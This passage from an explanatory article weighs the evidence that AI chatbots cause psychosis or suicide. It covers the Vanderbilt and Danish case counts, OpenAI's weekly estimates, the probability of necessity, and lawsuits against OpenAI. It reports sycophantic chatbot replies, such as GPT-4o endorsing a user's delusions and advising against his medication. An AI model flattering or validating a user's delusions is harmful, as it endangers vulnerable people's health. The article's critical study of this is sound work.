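| Patients in the records | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
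| Who could count as a case | Any psychiatric patient | Only patients with a psychotic disorder |
| Cases of apparent harm | 38 | 28 |
| Share of all patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

The Danish share is five times as high, but it includes patients with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, whom the Vanderbilt study could not count unless they were also psychotic. The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions are 0.02% of the total, much closer to Vanderbilt's figure.

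Both shares understate the risk to patients with psychosis, because the denominators include patients without it. Bergson and colleagues call their 0.013% "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis", but they divided by all patients in mental health care. If 5% of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the share among them would be about 0.26%, or 20 times as high. Estimating the risk to chatbot users with psychosis would require an even smaller denominator.

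But a typical hospital might find fewer cases than Vanderbilt did, because hospitals that had seen a rise in AI-related delusions had more reason to do such a study.

### First episodes and existing symptoms

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (18%) and 8 of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use (29%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Their colleague Julia Sheffield told Psychiatric News that these people are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Greater vulnerability early in the illness is plausible, since people who have had several episodes may have learned to recognise one.

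But the way hospitals keep records could produce much of the same difference. A man who has had schizophrenia for 15 years may have hundreds of notes, and at least one is likely to mention a neutral use of ChatGPT, such as finding a recipe. Neutral mentions will therefore come mostly from long-term patients, even if chatbots are equally risky for everyone. Doctors also tend to search harder for a cause when a person becomes psychotic for the first time. When a long-term patient relapses, doctors may blame the illness or missed medication and never ask about chatbots.

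Age may explain part of the gap between the patients with AI psychosis and those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The median age was 27.5 in the first group and 36.5 in the second, and younger people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode.

The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases (64%) and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. This is consistent with the high share of first episodes, because symptoms often build up before anyone diagnoses psychosis. Of the 28 people, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. The existing symptoms make confounding by distress harder to rule out, because a delusion that was already growing might have kept growing without the chatbot.

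Counting all first episodes of psychosis would be fairer, because staff record them whether or not they ask about chatbots. If chatbots caused a lot of new psychosis, the total should rise, but only a large effect would be detectable. Vanderbilt's 17 first-episode cases come to about five a year, but if the hospital saw 500 first episodes a year, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 20.

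### Whether the timing points to GPT-4o

The hospital team documented 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this timing coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but say their study design cannot establish causation.

If GPT-4o had made no difference and cases were spread evenly over time, about 16 of the 28 would have come after its release, because about 57% of the study period did. The actual number was 24 (86%). Chance would produce 24 or more only about once in 800 tries, so something did change. There were about 4.5 times as many cases per month after the release as before it.

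An obvious candidate is the number of people using chatbots. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch and over 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). Suppose the number of users at Vanderbilt was on average five times as high after May 2024 as before, and that the risk to each user never changed. The expected share of cases after the release is then

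(0.57 × 5) / (0.57 × 5 + 0.43 × 1) = 87%,

or about 24 of the 28, which is what the study found. If doctors also became twice as likely to write down a patient's chatbot use, we would expect 26. The fivefold increase is a guess, but growth of that order needs no help from GPT-4o to explain the timing.

The period after the release is also a poor measure of exposure to GPT-4o. It includes about eight months after August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. ChatGPT also appears by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases.

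The dates of the 17 neutral mentions would be a better check, though so few mentions could give only a rough answer. If about 86% of them also came after May 2024, the rise in AI psychosis probably reflects more use and more note-taking. If they were spread evenly over the study period, the case against GPT-4o would be stronger. In tests with replayed conversations, GPT-4o's replies went along with delusions far more than newer models' replies did, which is much stronger evidence against it than these dates.

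### OpenAI's figures

A chatbot company can estimate cases without waiting for doctors to record them. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
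|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign.

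OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, reviewed them with outside clinicians, and used an automated system to flag conversations that matched. It has said little else about the method. A member of the company's wellbeing council told The Observer that the council doesn't know how OpenAI arrived at the psychosis figure.

OpenAI says it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. As with the software in the Replika study, false alarms can then outnumber real cases. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 160,000 people correctly and 400,000 wrongly, for a total of 560,000. The count could also be too low, because the system will miss people who are ill but write nothing strange.

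Even a perfect count of cases would not show how ChatGPT affects its users. Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide during 2024. Suicidal thinking is so common in this large group of likely users that a weekly rate of 0.15% for explicit planning or intent could easily occur even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, or if it prevented some crises.

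A change over time might be more informative, but there is little data to compare. In early 2025, when ChatGPT was becoming more sycophantic, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. It has since said that its estimates "may significantly change as we learn more", and it warned from the start that later measurements might not be comparable. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. Multiplying that by 0.07% gives 840,000 people, but this estimate holds only if neither the users nor the model's effect on them has changed since October 2025, which is unlikely. OpenAI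 could at least rule out changes in measurement by running one fixed version of its detection system on conversations from several dates.

Vanderbilt's 0.013% and OpenAI's 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages measure different things, so they can't converge, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's. Vanderbilt's figure is a share of patients over 176 weeks, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in one week. Over 176 weeks, OpenAI's share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 12%, if different people did each week. The share of messages isn't comparable either, since one person can write thousands of them. OpenAI also counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt raters counted only diagnosed patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

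The Danish figure of 38 in 54,000 happens to be 0.07% as well, and that match means just as little.

### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

The earlier estimate that about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, whatever the chatbot did, depends on assumptions worth checking. In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a rough estimate from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide. He supposed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 a week, and said, "We probably didn't save their lives."

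The earlier estimate started from the number of users instead. For the 800 million users of October 2025, at 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, it gives

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year,

or about 1,400 a week. With 1.2 billion users, it would be 108,000 a year. These are deaths of people who use ChatGPT, and most of them may never have mentioned suicide to it.

Suppose users open ChatGPT three days a week on average, and that this doesn't change as they approach death. Then three-sevenths of those who die would have used it on their last day. The table compares a chatbot that prevents some suicides with one that has no effect and one that causes some.

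| Effect of the chatbot | Suicides among users each year | Users who talked to it on their last day |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents a tenth of suicides | 64,800 | 27,800 |
| None | 72,000 | 30,900 |
| Adds a tenth | 79,200 | 33,900 |

Someone who collected final conversations would find tens of thousands in every row. A family that finds one on a dead relative's phone has learned something important about that person's last hours, but we would expect such conversations to exist whether chatbots cause suicides, prevent them or do neither. If the chatbot encouraged the person to die, however, coincidence does not explain what it wrote.

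The rate of 9 per 100,000 is about right. WHO's *Suicide data* reports 727,000 suicides in 2021, or about 9.2 per 100,000 for a world population of 7.9 billion. The age-adjusted rate was 8.9, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). The data end in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, which helps because a later rate would already include any effect ChatGPT has had.

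The true suicide rate could well be higher. Only 86 of the 183 countries in WHO's estimates have death records good enough to use directly, and WHO thinks under-reporting and misclassification are probably worse for suicide than for most other causes of death.

ChatGPT's users may not die by suicide at the world's average rate. Regional rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). Among 800 million people, those rates would mean 32,000 and 92,000 deaths a year, and the US rate of about 14 would mean 112,000. If a fifth of the world's population is too young to use chatbots, and hardly any suicides occur among them, the rate for everyone else is about 11. Users' rate could also be lower if they are better off than average, or higher if they are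 more distressed. The calculation also treats each account as one person and assumes that the number of users stays constant through the year.

The expected number of deaths is still large after any of these corrections. Even the lowest rate gives more than 600 a week, so a few dozen publicised deaths do not show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. They do not rule out an increase either. If ChatGPT raised users' risk by just 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, many more than journalists and lawyers have found, and no count of known cases would reveal them.

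## Judging whether a chatbot caused harm in a single case

Case counts don't show whether a chatbot caused a particular person's death. Judging a single case requires answering three separate questions: whether the chatbot behaved badly, whether its replies contributed at all to what happened, and, hardest of all, whether the person would have avoided the outcome without the chatbot.

The answers can differ. Ruth's and Owen's chatbots both behaved badly by agreeing with bleak thoughts. Ruth's played no part in her crisis, but Owen would have stayed out of hospital without his chatbot. The man with the letter in the post died because of a conversation, so the chatbot contributed, but he would have died the next day anyway. A chatbot can also do harm while behaving well. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might stay up four nights in a row asking it about astronomy, get polite and accurate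 answers, and become manic from lack of sleep.

A transcript is usually enough to establish the chatbot's conduct, because it records what the chatbot wrote. It also gives some evidence of contribution, since it may show whether a belief appeared before or after the chatbot endorsed it. But it is rarely enough to establish necessity, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

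The public evidence is mostly chat transcripts. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles whose evidence they could classify, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical records. Readers of such articles can often see what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the person had slept, taken drugs or been ill before.

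### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a person who used the chatbot and had the bad outcome would have avoided it otherwise:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0, given that the person used the chatbot and had the bad outcome).

Nobody can calculate this from one person's history, but the risks in comparable groups put limits on it. If p1 is the risk with the chatbot and p0 the risk without it, and nothing confounds the comparison,

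max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1).

Suppose 3 in every 1,000 people reach a crisis when they use the chatbot, and 2 in every 1,000 do without it. The chatbot must have caused at least one of the three crises, because otherwise the total wouldn't have risen. The probability that it caused any particular one is therefore at least (3 − 2) / 3, or one third.

One third is the exact value only if the chatbot never prevents a crisis. If it does prevent some, it must have caused more of the three to bring the total back up. (PN is the fraction negatively affected divided by p1.)

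| Crises prevented per 1,000 users | Crises caused per 1,000 users | PN for each of the three crises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

Some American judges have required a doubled risk before finding that an exposure probably caused someone's illness, because the lower limit on PN then reaches one half. If nothing confounds the comparison, a ratio above 2 shows that the exposure was probably necessary, but a ratio below 2 doesn't show that it probably wasn't. In the example, the ratio is 1.5, but PN is above one half if the chatbot also prevents more than one crisis per 2,000 users. A company that cites the low ratio in its defence therefore weakens its case if it also claims that its chatbot prevents many crises.

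The limit also depends on the comparison group. A chatbot might add one crisis per 1,000 users both among people with a psychiatric history and among people without one. If the rate rises from 10 to 11 per 1,000 in people with a history, the lower limit is 1/11, or 9%. If it rises from 0.2 to 1.2 per 1,000 in people without one, the lower limit is 1/1.2, or 83%. A crisis in someone with no psychiatric history is therefore stronger evidence that the chatbot caused harm, even though the chatbot adds the same risk in both groups.

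No study has yet produced unconfounded estimates of p1 and p0 for chatbots and suicide or psychosis, so doctors and courts have to argue from the details of each case.

### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient face the same problem. They ask whether the reaction came after the drug, whether anything else could explain it, whether the patient improved after stopping it, whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, and whether the drug could plausibly have this effect. The Naranjo scale turns ten such questions into a score. A World Health Organization system sorts cases into grades such as probable, possible and unlikely.

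These methods help doctors organise their judgment but can't replace it. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* notes that the WHO system relies heavily on expert interpretation, so raters differ. The rating also depends on the method. In *A multi-center cross-sectional study of Chinese Herbal Medicine-Drug adverse reactions*, three experts applied both methods to the same 18 reports. They judged 12 of the reactions unlikely to come from the herbal medicine on the WHO system but rated 12 as possible on the Naranjo scale, so at least six reports were rated unlikely on the first and possible on the second.

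The method works better for psychosis than for suicide, because nobody can see whether a person who has died would have improved if they had stopped using the chatbot. Even with psychosis, people usually stop using the chatbot when they enter hospital, where they also get medication and sleep, so any improvement may have other causes.

### Two published cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, the 26-year-old who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She worked in medicine and had a 36-hour sleep deficit from being on call when she started using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him. But as she pressed it through another sleepless night, it listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection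 tools" were emerging. A psychiatric hospital admitted her a few hours after ChatGPT told her she wasn't crazy.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking several drugs at a recreational event, he slept about five hours in six nights and talked intensively to GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. The chatbot told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It also advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

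| Question | Ms. A | The man in his thirties |
|---|---|---|
| Did chatbot use come first? | Before the delusion took hold, but after she had lost sleep | No; the recorded conversation began after the drug use |
| What else could explain the illness? | Lost sleep, a prescribed stimulant, earlier depression and anxiety, a tendency to magical thinking | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol; lost sleep; debt, work stress and bereavement |
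| Did it improve when use stopped? | Yes, but she was also taking antipsychotics and had stopped the stimulant | Yes, but he was also sleeping, off drugs and, at first, taking an antipsychotic |
| Did it return when use resumed? | Yes, about three months later, after she lost sleep again | Unknown; he cut down his use |
| Is there a plausible mechanism? | ChatGPT encouraged the belief | ChatGPT praised his beliefs and advised against his medication |

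Ms. A's relapse is the closest either case comes to giving a patient the same drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but several things changed at once. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. The delusions returned only after she lost sleep because of air travel. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say this episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement.

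Both of her episodes followed lost sleep, but only the first involved much encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that sleep mattered more. ChatGPT may still have contributed, because the second episode may have revived a belief built up during the first, and she spent part of the sleepless period before the first episode talking to ChatGPT.

Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that ChatGPT clearly helped Ms. A's delusions form, but they left open whether chatbots can induce psychosis in people who are not already prone to it. According to UCSF (2026), Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which does not assume a cause. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. It could still have been a necessary one. If either a good night's sleep or not using ChatGPT would have been enough to keep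 Ms. A well, then the lost sleep and the chatbot were both necessary. ChatGPT probably contributed to her first episode and may have been necessary for it, but its necessity is unproven.

For the man in his thirties, Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. That seems right for the start of his illness, but ChatGPT may have affected his treatment. In the emergency department, he refused an antipsychotic, olanzapine, and cited the chatbot's advice. He accepted it after admission to a ward, where his care plan included "no ChatGPT". This change suggests that the chatbot had put him off treatment. But he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after agreeing to restrictions on his chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time even without the chatbot's advice.

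He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor. This is useful evidence about the first chatbot's conduct because it shows that a better reply was possible, but it doesn't show that he would have followed that advice when he was ill.

Other published cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who became manic after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. She also had a family history of mood disorder, a probable viral illness and a habit of drinking energy drinks. She then had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, so she might have become ill at some point anyway. But she recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, so lost sleep may be how the chatbot harmed her rather than a separate explanation for her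 mania.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 19-year-old whose chatbot told him that "all chemicals are poisons". He seemed not to respond to antipsychotic tablets, but improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, restored his contact with other people and taught him about his illness and safer chatbot use. The improvement suggests he had not been taking his tablets. It is weaker evidence that he would have taken them without the chatbot, since many people with psychosis stop their medication.

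A long list of such cases can seem like stronger evidence than it is. The 35 clinical cases that Abesadze and colleagues refer to are publications, including a survey of 1,004 students and an opinion article. Even ten case reports do not establish whether the chatbot was necessary for the harm if each leaves out what happened to comparable people without a chatbot.

### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object

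Flathers and colleagues sorted the roles a chatbot can play in psychosis into four types (*Characterizing the spiral*). Only some of these roles imply that the person would have fared better without the chatbot.

| Role | What the chatbot does | What the role implies about the person without it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | No psychosis, at least at that time |
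| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | Milder symptoms, but perhaps the same crisis |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | A different story, but perhaps an equally severe illness |
| Object | Becomes the subject of a delusion | Nothing; the delusion might have been about television instead |

Bergson and colleagues applied these types to the 28 Vanderbilt patients in whom chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychosis. They found 18 amplifiers, 3 catalysts, 6 objects and no coauthors, and one case fitted none of the types. They may have missed coauthors because the records lacked detail. A doctor's note might mention that a patient believed ChatGPT was sending him messages, but it is unlikely to describe how that belief developed over 300 exchanges.

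The raters agreed on 83.3% of the cases, which shows that they read the notes in much the same way, but they could still have been wrong about the cause. To call a chatbot a catalyst or an amplifier, a rater has to assume something about how the patient would have fared without it, so the label can't be evidence for that assumption. Ms. A could fall into either category, depending on whether someone with depression, anxiety and a tendency to magical thinking counts as previously healthy.

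### How the law treats causation

In most civil cases, the person suing must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This roughly means that PN is above one half. California courts, where families have brought most of the cases against OpenAI, ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. They generally don't count conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway, except when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as when two fires merge and burn down a house.

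Lawsuits often involve a narrower comparison than one between using the chatbot and not using one at all. For a claim of defective design, the comparison is with a safer version of the chatbot. A claim that OpenAI failed to warn users depends on what a proper warning would have changed.

Suicide raises a further difficulty because courts traditionally treated it as an intervening act, a free choice that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. Courts made exceptions if the defendant had made the person unable to resist the impulse, or had a duty to protect them, as a psychiatric hospital does. Many courts also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. OpenAI estimates that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it would now have difficulty claiming that it could not foresee suicidal users. But even if a company should have expected a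 suicide, that doesn't show that a different reply would have prevented it.

Under the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, a regulator must show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, but the resulting harm need only be reasonably likely. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a man into giving up his medication. The regulator would have to show that he would otherwise have kept taking it, but would not have to wait for him to relapse. Tappin notes that the ban applies even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone. By mid-2026, Tappin was still waiting for the first major enforcement case.

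### What families allege and what courts have decided

Most of what the public knows about the American lawsuits comes from allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant and therapist, and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations but didn't. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

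If OpenAI is right about his history, he was at higher risk even without ChatGPT, which makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT was necessary for the harm. The 100 referrals are evidence only of how ChatGPT behaved, and they don't settle that question either, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still write something dangerous.

Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If true, this would be strong evidence about how OpenAI acted and what harm it could have foreseen, but it would not show that any of the four people would otherwise have lived. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging, according to Fortune, that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he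 killed her and then himself.

The main rulings so far in the cases against OpenAI are about procedure. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A federal judge refused to halt a separate case over the Adams killing, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. One of his reasons, according to the Daily Journal, was that the risks a company knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

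Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main charge as being that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can generally prove that a company misled parents without proving that a particular child would otherwise have been unharmed, so the states may win these cases without settling whether a chatbot caused harm to any particular child.

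The best-known case against Character.AI also ended without a finding on whether the chatbot caused harm. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death, since companies may pay to avoid a trial whether or not they are at fault.

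### Whether anyone can assign blame

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that experts know too little about suicide for anyone to blame a chatbot. It cites a review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. It also describes Marisa Russello, who felt ill at the cinema, was overcome by despair on the way home, and attempted suicide that night. The article argues that if psychiatrists can't predict such a crisis, lawyers shouldn't claim to know that it would have passed without a chatbot.

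This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about necessity, but not to assume that chatbots make no difference. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer either, yet they can say that smoking caused most of the cases among smokers because they know how much it raises the risk. Nobody has measured how much chatbots change the risk of suicide. Russello's story also suggests that chatbots could make a difference, because she survived when something interrupted her attempt. If a chance event can save someone, a badly timed message might also lead to a death.

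Families and clinicians cite the content of chat transcripts. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died after talking to ChatGPT about philosophy. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that "eudaimonia", a Greek idea of living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man. The match suggests that the conversations and his despair had become connected. To judge whether the conversations contributed to his death, a court would need to know whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced the idea, and whether he painted the picture before or after those sessions. Even then, it would not know whether he would have lived without the conversations.

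One reader of the Techdirt article suggested leaving causation aside and asking whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. That test works well for regulators and public criticism, since encouraging someone to die is wrong whatever happens next, but a wrongful death claim requires a causal link as well as negligence. Doubt about the cause does not excuse a company from responsibility for its product. Jutla, who doubted that ChatGPT was the sole cause of Ms. A's psychosis, also wrote a letter criticising the emphasis on users' "AI literacy" for deflecting responsibility.

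In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal counted 11 suicides that reports had linked to chatbots, but stressed that this didn't mean the chatbots had caused them. In one study, roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the previous week, and nobody concludes from this alone that the professionals were to blame. Many such meetings would occur by coincidence, as would many final conversations with ChatGPT. But she doesn't think this excuses a company whose product is reckless or negligent, just as it wouldn't excuse a therapist who encouraged a patient to die.

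### When users say a chatbot saved their life

Freedenthal also collected accounts from people who credit ChatGPT with keeping them alive. One woman told the Boston Globe that it had several times stopped her from killing herself. The 30 Replika users who said their chatbot had helped them avoid suicide brought this up without being asked, so others in that study may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

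These accounts deserve the same scrutiny as the harmful cases. For someone who used the chatbot and stayed safe, the corresponding question is how likely it is that they would not have stayed safe without it. In a hypothetical group at very high risk, 10% would attempt suicide over some period without the chatbot and 8% do with it. Of every 1,000 users, 920 make no attempt. The chatbot prevented at least 20 attempts and at most 100, so between 2% and 11% of those 920 people avoided an attempt because of it. The chatbot would be valuable, but most of its users who stayed safe would have done so anyway. People who credit it with saving them were probably in more danger than the average member of the group, so it may have prevented an attempt for a larger share of them.

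An anonymous software engineer wrote that she had set an alarm to go off every three minutes and tried to survive until the next one. When she decided to end her life, she first showed ChatGPT her suicide note. It drew on their earlier conversations to answer each of her reasons for dying, and she did not go ahead.

If the engineer's account is accurate, ChatGPT responded well. The timing fits, and the mechanism is plausible. She had confided in nobody else, so she may have had little other help that night. But she had already survived many three-minute intervals, the crisis might have passed anyway, and showing someone the note may mean that part of her hoped for a reply. Outsiders can't check her story, and Freedenthal mentions a viral account of ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack that turned out to be a hoax. If her story is true, ChatGPT probably contributed and may have made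 the difference, as in Ms. A's first episode.
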